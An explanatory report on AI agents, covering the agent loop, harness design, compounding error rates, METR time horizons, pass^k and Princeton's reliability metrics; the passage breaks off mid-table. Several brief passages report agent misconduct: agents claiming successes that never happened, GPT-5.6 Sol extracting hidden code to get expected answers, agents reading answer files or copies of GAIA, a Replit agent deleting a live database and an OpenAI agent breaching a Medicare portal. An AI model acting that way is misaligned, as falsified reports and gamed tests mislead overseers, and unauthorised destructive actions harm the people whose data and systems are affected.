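# AI agents that take actions: how reliable they must be, and the human work of keeping them working

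## What an agent is and how it differs from a chat model

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. The action can be almost anything a computer can do, such as searching a database, editing a file, sending an email or paying out money. A chat model is the same kind of language model, but it only returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. A company that uses an agent needs to know how reliably it acts and how much human work it will take to keep it reliable when the model, the tools or the task changes.

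### Language models, context windows and tool calls

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text until it can produce a plausible and useful continuation of whatever text it receives. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as integers, and generates its reply one token at a time. Each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that this limit covers input and output together, so a very long input leaves little room for the reply.

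A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, and its weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it. A chat seems continuous only because the software sends the conversation so far along with every new message. An agent's software does the same, but the history it sends also includes every action and result, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, all models recall information less accurately as the context window fills, though some decline more gradually than others. The usual remedy is to replace the history with a summary once it passes a certain length, but the summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

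A model by itself can only produce text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that outside software recognises as a request and executes. Developers give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. Codex, for instance, has a tool called "shell" that runs a command on the user's computer. If the model outputs a call to "shell" with a command that displays a file, Codex runs the command and adds the file's contents to the next prompt. The model never accesses the file directly, because ordinary code handles every request. That code can refuse a request or hold it until a person approves.

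### The agent loop

Put together, these pieces give a short algorithm.

1. Read the state. The software assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools, the task and the record of the run so far.
2. Choose an action. The model receives the prompt and returns either a tool call or a final message. If it returns a final message, the run ends.
3. Execute the action. Software carries out the tool call.
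4. Record the result. The software adds the call and its outcome to the record.
5. Go back to step 1, unless the run has reached a limit on steps, time or cost.

Working systems stay close to this cycle. The system in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) goes through a set-up phase and then repeats the same cycle, but after each result it also checks whether the accumulated text has grown long enough to need condensing. The full record of actions and results in one run is called its trajectory.

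In step 2, the model decides when the work is finished. Its final message might say that a file now exists or that a customer has the money, but nothing in the bare loop checks whether this is true. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) describes the resulting failure, in which an agent meets an obstacle and reports a success that never happened.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), named for "reasoning" and "acting", gave the loop its standard form. In the paper's notation, the agent at time t receives an observation oₜ from its environment and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). The context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is everything the agent has seen and done up to that point. *ReAct* added the set L of all pieces of language to the set of possible actions A, so that the agent chooses from A ∪ L. An action from L, called a "thought", has no effect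 on the environment and brings back no observation, but it joins the context and so can influence the next choice.

Yao and colleagues tried this on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training in the main experiments. In a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, the method beat systems that had learned from thousands of examples, by 34 and 10 percentage points. On questions that required combining several Wikipedia articles, it did slightly worse than reasoning without tools, with 27.4% correct against 29.4%. In a sample they labelled by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. Faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of the failures with tools and 16% without. The model is long obsolete, but the result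 still suggests that access to real data removes some errors and introduces others.

### Where the borders lie

A workflow falls between a chat model and an agent. Programmers fix its sequence of steps in advance, and a model carries out some of them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes a workflow, which the program's code directs, from an agent, in which the model directs the process.

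A shop could handle refunds with a workflow or an agent. In the workflow, a model sorts incoming messages into questions, refund requests and technical problems, and code takes each refund request through fixed steps: find the order, compare the delivery date with the return period, pay or decline, and have the model draft the letter. As an agent, the model gets the same tools and a goal, and chooses the steps itself. If a customer quotes the wrong order number, the agent can try searching by email address, while the workflow can handle the mistake only if a programmer anticipated it. But the workflow is more predictable, and Anthropic advises developers to build the simplest thing that works and to keep agents for problems where the number of steps can't be predicted.

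de Macedo proposes a yes-or-no test for the software that turns a model into an agent. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools that can perceive and alter something outside it; manage what enters and leaves the context window; and include at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. A fixed pipeline fails on the loop.

The distinction between agents and other systems is less clear in real products. A chat product that searches the web before it answers is running a small loop with read-only tools. A workflow can hand one of its steps to an agent. An agent that needs a clerk's approval for every payment doesn't make the most important decision itself. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the loop to distinguish agents but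 treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which approval checkpoints can raise or lower. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that the field has no agreed definition and uses a looser one, any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A refund workflow might well qualify under that definition, so two statistics about "agents" may not count the same things.

### A refund agent at work

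In November 2026, Amazon Web Services added refund-processing agents to its customer-service product, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Researchers have also tested such agents in simulation for some time. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, includes a simulated retail shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. *CAST* (2026) counts 15 tools there, seven of which change the shop's records, and 115 tasks such as cancellations, returns and exchanges.

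In a simpler example, a shop has an agent with four tools, which find orders, retrieve the refund policy, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund, but gives no order number.

The software puts the complaint, the shop's instructions and the list of tools into the prompt. The model returns a call to the order tool with the customer's email address, and the result shows a $40 kettle delivered 12 days ago and a toaster from last spring. The model then looks up the policy on damaged goods, which allows a full refund within 30 days, and submits a $40 refund request for the kettle order. Code checks that the amount does not exceed the price paid, and the payment system issues the refund and returns a confirmation number. The model calls the email tool with a message giving the refund amount and when to expect it. After these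 four tool calls, the model returns a short message for the shop's log and the run ends.

A chat model given the same complaint would have written a letter, perhaps an excellent one that apologized and explained what usually happens with damaged goods. It would not have had the kettle's delivery date unless an employee pasted in the order, and that employee would still have had to read the draft, check the account and issue the refund. If the draft had named the toaster by mistake, the employee would have had a chance to notice.

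Testers also have to judge agents and chat models differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a run in τ-bench succeeds only if the shop's database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. An agent that writes a perfect letter but doesn't issue a required refund would therefore fail.

### Four differences that matter

The refund agent's actions have real-world effects, some of which cannot be undone. The agent uses the result of each action to choose the next, and often nobody reviews an action before it takes effect. None of this is true of a draft that a chat model shows an employee.

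How often agents take irreversible actions depends heavily on the job. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the classified calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The study's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and the refund agent sends one in nearly every run, as one of its four calls. The refund itself is arguably irreversible too, since the shop can ask for its money back but may not get it.

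Each step in the example depends on the last. If the first search had found only the toaster, the agent could have based the amount, the refund and the letter on the wrong order. A single early error can lead to several.

The claim about missing review needs qualifying, because 73% of tool calls in the same sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. However, having a human in the loop in some way does not mean that a person looked at that particular call. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

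Even when an agent asks permission before acting, people usually grant it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one plainly dangerous command among routine ones. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. These figures come from the company that sells the product, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so people can scrutinize an agent's work when the question seems worth it. Since August 2026, the automated check has replaced action-by-action approval as the default on most of the product's subscription plans, and many agents' actions are now reviewed by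 other software instead of a person.

### The parts of the harness

Everything in an agent except the model is its harness. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) writes this as agent = model + harness, and distinguishes the part of the harness that comes with the product from the part that users add. A shop that buys a refund agent, for example, would get the loop from the vendor and supply the policy and the spending limits.

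Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight parts, each of which guards against a different kind of fault:

- Orchestration and planning put the steps in order and determine when a run branches or stops.
- Context and memory control what the model sees at each step and what the agent keeps for later, such as notes on a customer's earlier complaints.
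- Tool and action interfaces define the available actions and turn the model's text into real operations.
- Operational knowledge is the standing instructions and procedures, including the shop's rules on damaged goods.
- Sandboxing sets hard technical limits on which files, networks and systems the agent can reach.
- The permission model sorts actions into those the agent may take freely, those that need approval and those it may never take.
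- Verification, evaluation and observability check the agent's work and keep the logs that people need to diagnose a failure.
- The execution runtime saves progress, retries failed calls and cuts off runs that take too long.

Sandboxing and permissions seem similar, but one can fail while the other works. An agent confined to the shop's order system can still refund the wrong customer. Gertler and colleagues drew the eight parts from coding agents and hypothesize that they apply to other kinds of agents, though all eight have an obvious counterpart in the shop.

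The harness has a large effect on what a given model achieves. Gertler and colleagues report that, on a set of 50 mobile-software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. The exact ratio means little because the numbers are small and the comparison did not control for computing effort. But an older model, GPT-4o, showed a similar gap on a different test, solving 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness designed for them and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. Developers also now train models for use with particular harnesses, so the two are not entirely separate. An agent's score therefore applies to a specific combination of model and harness, and may change if either one does.

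## Why acting demands more reliability than answering

Someone who reads a chat model's reply can ignore a bad sentence and use the rest. But an agent's mistakes carry over into its later steps, so an error rate that is acceptable for a single answer can ruin a long task.

### Chained steps

Suppose that a task takes n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that a single failure ruins the run. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and so on, which gives

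P(success) = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the four-call refund from the kettle example succeeds 96% of the time, but a 100-step run succeeds only 37% of the time. To succeed in 90% of 100-step runs, the agent needs about 99.9% accuracy per step (0.9^(1/100)), which means making a tenth as many errors.

The same formula also gives the longest task an agent can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write the number of steps at which success falls to s as

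H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. A user of a chat model would hardly notice that improvement, but it lets an agent take on tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues see this as good news, because tests made of short tasks may understate the pace of progress.

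### Recovery

The formula is too pessimistic about agents that can fix their mistakes. Let c be the fraction of errors that some check catches and repairs before later steps depend on them. The failure rate per step then drops from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − c), so

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

With p at 99% and c at 90%, a 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, up from 37% without the check. Reducing the model's error rate to a tenth would give the same improvement, but a check is often easier to get.

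How high c can go depends on the error. Code can easily check whether a refund exceeds the price paid, but it's much harder to check whether the customer meant the kettle or the toaster, and a second call to the same model may well repeat the first call's misreading. Checks also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 2% of good steps will interrupt a 100-step run about twice, even though the run contains only one real error on average. If an action can't be undone, the check has to come before it.

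### When steps are not independent

Real errors cluster, so pⁿ can be badly wrong even when p is right. If an agent makes no errors on nine tasks in ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth, its average accuracy is still 99% per step. For 100-step tasks, pⁿ gives a success rate of 37%, but this agent completes about 90% of its runs because its errors are confined to one task in ten. Average step accuracy is therefore not enough to determine the success rate, which has to be measured over whole runs.

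But errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

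The researchers then rewrote the chat history to control how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, which suggests that a long context does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that developers train models to continue text in the most likely way, and after many mistakes the most likely continuation is another mistake. Larger models performed better with the long context, but they still made more errors when the history contained their own errors.

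The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Part of the reason may be that these models do not receive their earlier reasoning and so treat each turn as fresh. Removing the old history also helped the other models, but asking them to verify their own answers did not fully fix the problem. The task is artificial, although Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in more realistic agent tests.

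Self-conditioning is not a proven weakness of today's agents, because the leading models now reason before they answer. But task length still seems to matter for these models. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, giving them the same problems at two lengths. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the drop. So an agent that handles a step well in a short test may handle it less well in a longer job, even before anything has gone wrong.

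### The half-life hypothesis

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to do it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, popularized this approach. It times professionals on tasks, mostly in software, and then records how often agents succeed at tasks of each length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early results looked like radioactive decay. An agent seemed to have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, which survival analysts call a constant hazard rate. If T₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then its success rate at length t is

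S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

This is the same formula, pⁿ, with n counting minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

By this formula, the more reliable an agent must be, the shorter the tasks it can do. If it must succeed 80% of the time, it can do tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon (T₅₀). At 90% the fraction is about a seventh, and at 99% about a seventieth. Each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) makes the tasks another ten times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for it. METR estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

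Ord read the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. Humans seemed to do better on the longest tasks. They succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would have predicted about 6%. Ord cautioned that this could be an artifact of averaging people of different ability.

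The hypothesis lasted less than a year. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave it up in response to a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution,

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ]

where λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. A constant hazard corresponds to k = 1, and a k below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every model came out below 1, mostly near 0.6, while humans were at about 0.37.

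A falling hazard helps on very long tasks, but it shortens the horizon at high reliability because the success curve drops faster at the start. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Under a constant hazard, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. With k = 0.6, it would be under 40 seconds. Neither number is a measurement, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", since two curves that fit the data about equally well can differ by a factor of 20 there. METR publishes no horizons above 80%. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 99% figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort it.

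### METR's horizons at 50% and 80%

METR computes a horizon by running an agent six times on each task and fitting an S-shaped curve of success against the time the task takes a human. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column below is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

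| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

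A constant hazard would give a ratio of about 3 in every row. The gap is wider probably mainly because the time a task takes a person predicts only moderately well how hard it is for an agent. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Shorter tasks also include some that an agent nearly always fails. An agent therefore reaches 80% overall only at lengths where such tasks are rare, which are much shorter than the length at which they balance the easy ones.

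This also casts doubt on the idea that the hazard falls during a task. The hazard might instead stay constant during each task but be higher on some tasks than on others. The long tasks agents complete would then mostly be those with low hazards, so the average hazard would seem to decline. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's cannot rule this out whenever the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, as it is for every model in the table. A hazard that rises during a task would also fit those curves.

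The time horizons in the table are rough estimates. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours at 50% success and from 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%, and METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has so few tasks that long. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally either (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them, as large as the normal spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed in the same checks.

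Cheating by newer models makes their test results harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

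Even a perfect measurement would cover only tidy, self-contained tasks that software can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with data OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside the companies. For September 2026, the projected 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, while the internal figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from another index of ability, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Still, METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and a gap this large is hard to attribute entirely to the extrapolation.

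### pass@k and pass^k

Two agents can both average 80% on the same ten tasks and still behave very differently. One might solve the same eight tasks every time and always fail the other two, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any of the ten on each attempt.

Two measures based on repeated attempts separate them. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and its attempts are independent, then

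pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵢᵏ

For the first agent, both measures are 80% for every k. For the second, pass@8 is over 99.99% and pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same eight tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |

pass@k is the relevant number when failed attempts are harmless and someone can recognize a good one. A programmer with a solid set of tests can let the second agent try eight times and keep whatever passes. A shop can't do that with refunds, because an agent that tries eight times may pay eight times. What matters there is whether eight customers with the same complaint all get the right result, which is what pass^k measures.

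The first agent is also easier to manage. Once the shop knows which two kinds of request it fails at, staff can take those over, and the agent will be right every time on the rest. Staff can't do this with the second agent, because any request might be among the one in five that fail.

Real agents fall in between, and on METR's tasks they look more like the first. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that when an agent attempted the same METR task several times, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In another analysis Zhao cites, requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4, compared with the factor of 4 expected under a constant hazard with equally hard tasks.

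Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in y of n attempts at a task, the standard estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 2, that gives 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, but that method's estimates are slightly too high on average. Consistency is only one part of reliability. Researchers have proposed twelve separate metrics for reliability as a whole.

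### The cost of rare severe errors

All of these measures treat failures equally, whether the agent misspelled a name or emptied an account. Suppose a refund agent handles 10,000 requests and makes four calls for each, at 99% accuracy per call. About 394 runs will fail. The costs below are invented, but the pattern is realistic enough.

| Error | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing email that leads to a second inquiry | 300 | $4 | $1,200 |
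| Refund for the wrong item | 78 | $40 | $3,120 |
| Customer's details sent to a stranger | 15 | $400 | $6,000 |
| One run that refunds 750 orders at $40 each | 1 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **394** | | **$40,320** |

A single run accounts for about three quarters of the loss. All 750 of its refunds would also have passed the check in the kettle example, because none exceeded the price paid.

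A rival agent might make twice as many of the first three errors but never send out refunds in bulk. It would fail 786 times, for a success rate of 92% against the first agent's 96%, yet it would cost the shop $20,640, about half as much. A buyer who went by the success rate would choose the agent that costs the shop more.

Testing doesn't easily reveal the difference. If the disastrous error occurs once in 10,000 runs, a trial of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of not showing it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without the error. Few shops will run that many, so it usually makes more sense to limit the damage one run can do, for example with a cap on total refunds per hour.

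Two real incidents show the possible consequences. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin restored the data, so the main losses were time and trust. Without a way to roll back the database, the same action could have destroyed a business and would have belonged in the bottom row of the table.

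In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and the government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government planned tighter rules in response, so a company that counted only the direct damage would have badly underestimated the consequences.

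### Reviewed and unattended use

An agent may be worth using as an assistant but too costly to leave working alone, even if its error rate is the same. In the refund example, its errors cost the shop an average of $4.03 per request. If an employee checks each refund before it goes out and catches 90% of each kind of error, the expected loss falls from $40,320 to $4,032. Review therefore saves money if it costs less than $3.63 per refund. At $1 per refund, review and the remaining errors would together cost the shop $14,032, about a third of the expected loss without review.

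The value of human review depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, human testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who caught no more than that here would save the shop about $5,500 and cost it $10,000. Human review therefore isn't worth much as a safeguard until someone has measured how often the reviewer notices mistakes.

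Review also divides a long run into short blocks that can be redone separately. Suppose a careful person checks the work after every ten steps of the 100-step run that succeeds 37% of the time, and sends back anything wrong. Each block of ten succeeds 90% of the time, so the agent needs about 11 blocks on average to complete ten good ones. An agent that would usually fail on its own then finishes the job with about a tenth more work, plus the reviewer's time. This only works if a bad block can be undone, which is true of draft code but not of money already paid out.

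An unattended agent doesn't have to be perfect. Employees send wrong refunds too, and a shop might let an agent handle small payments unattended if its mistakes cost less than the wages it saves. But the tolerable error rate depends on the worst thing the agent can do, and current models don't seem ready to do much work without review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

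## How reliability is measured apart from ability

The success rate of a shop's refund agent doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same requests every time, whether an oddly worded complaint causes errors, whether the agent can tell that a refund has gone wrong, or how bad its worst mistakes are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures these things separately, with twelve metrics intended to be independent of raw ability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website has the full scores.

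The metrics fall under four headings, which the group took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

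Rabanser and colleagues don't use the usual engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. They avoid it because it requires a fixed mix of tasks, a fixed environment and an agreed meaning of failure, and agents have none of these. An agent can succeed and fail at once, for example by paying the right refund without first checking who the customer is.

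### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and record p̂, the share of runs that succeed. The task then scores

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half of them succeed. Four successes in five runs give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Five failures in five give 1, the same as five successes, so a high score is no merit by itself. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows a weak model from March 2024 that succeeded in only 20.5% of its runs on a set of airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, because it failed most of the tasks every time.

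Using only a few runs slightly inflates an agent's outcome consistency score. An agent that succeeded or failed at random with equal odds would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0, because chance would make its results on some tasks look more consistent. Scores quoted from the February 2026 preprint are too low, which is a more serious error. Princeton explains that the preprint's formula overstated the spread between runs, which pushed the score of every task with mixed results below zero, and the software then rounded it up to zero. Four readers noticed the error, and the version published at the ICML conference uses the formula above.

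Three more metrics compare how the agent reaches its result in different runs of the same task. The first compares the mix of actions, such as how many searches and database changes each run contains. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The third, resource consistency, measures how much cost, time and tool calls vary between runs. It is calculated as exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of each resource divided by its mean, averaged over the resources. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same task is hard to budget for even if both succeed.

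### Robustness

The robustness metrics are all ratios. For fault robustness, testers make some tool calls fail and compute

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 72% with faults scores 0.9 for fault robustness, the second rate divided by the first. The same ratio gives environment robustness when testers change the format of tools and data, and prompt robustness when they reword the task. An agent that completes 20% of its tasks under all conditions scores 1 on all three measures.

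The changes to the environment do not alter its meaning. For instance, a departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and a field called flight_number becomes flightNumber. Rabanser and colleagues did not test larger changes, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganized database. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each task in five ways, in the style of a hurried user. One version read "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

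The fault test is milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. The test simulates a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, in 20% of calls. But in the published pseudocode, the software retries the call up to three times before passing the fault to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, in that order, so all three fail about one time in ten. If the experiments ran this way, a fault reached the agent in only about 2% of calls, and the agent had a four-in-five chance of encountering no faults in a run of ten calls.

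### Predictability

After each run, Rabanser and colleagues had the agent rate its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. They chose this method because most customers of the leading models have no access to better measures, such as the model's internal probabilities.

Calibration measures whether the ratings are right on average. Testers sort the N runs into bins by confidence and compute

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

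where n_b is the number of runs in bin b, ȳ_b is the share of them that succeeded and c̄_b is their average confidence. Suppose that an agent rates 60 refunds at 90% and gets 45 of them right (75%), and rates another 40 at 60% and gets 20 right (50%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.87.

A calibrated agent can still be useless for finding mistakes. If it gets 80% of refunds right and rates every one at 80%, the shop learns nothing about which refunds to check. Discrimination measures whether the ratings tell good runs from bad ones:

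discrimination = pairs in which the success has the higher rating / all pairs of one success and one failure

If an agent gives two correct refunds confidence ratings of 90% and 70% and a wrong one 80%, it ranks one pair correctly and one incorrectly. Its score is 0.5, which random ratings would also get on average. If an agent has good discrimination, a shop can pay the high-confidence refunds automatically and send the rest to staff, even if the percentages are inaccurate.

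The third metric, the Brier score, combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

### Safety

For safety, GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation. Harm severity, despite its name, is higher when violations are milder. It is 1 minus the average weight of the violations, where a run's worst violation counts 0.25 if it is low in severity, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The two combine as

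safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 a compliance score of 0.936 and a harm severity score of 0.400. The model broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, and these violations had an average weight of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962.

The weights are too close together to reflect how much worse rare disasters are. In the example of the 10,000 refund requests, a confusing email cost the shop $4 and a run that sent out 750 wrong refunds cost $30,000, but the second would count at most four times as much as the first. Because averages hide such cases, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They use the Brier score alone to represent predictability.

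### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each has one short correct answer. Humans get more than 90% right. The second is the airline half of τ-bench, the customer-service simulation whose retail half appeared earlier. Rabanser's team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel.

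The paper describes running each task five times, with the models' randomness set to zero wherever users can control it. The airline scores, however, fit only three runs per task. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that figure.

GAIA needed repairs too. The Princeton group found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, that some file paths revealed the test's name, and that agents had looked up answers on websites hosting copies of the test. The group fixed all three problems before producing the published scores.

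### What the scores show

Accuracy rose far more than reliability. The table shows both for seven of the 15 models. The figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, its *Provider* page for Google, its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and the pages for individual models.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | Airline accuracy | Airline reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 13% | 0.69 | 21% | 0.70 |
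| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 53% | 0.78 | 72% | 0.81 |
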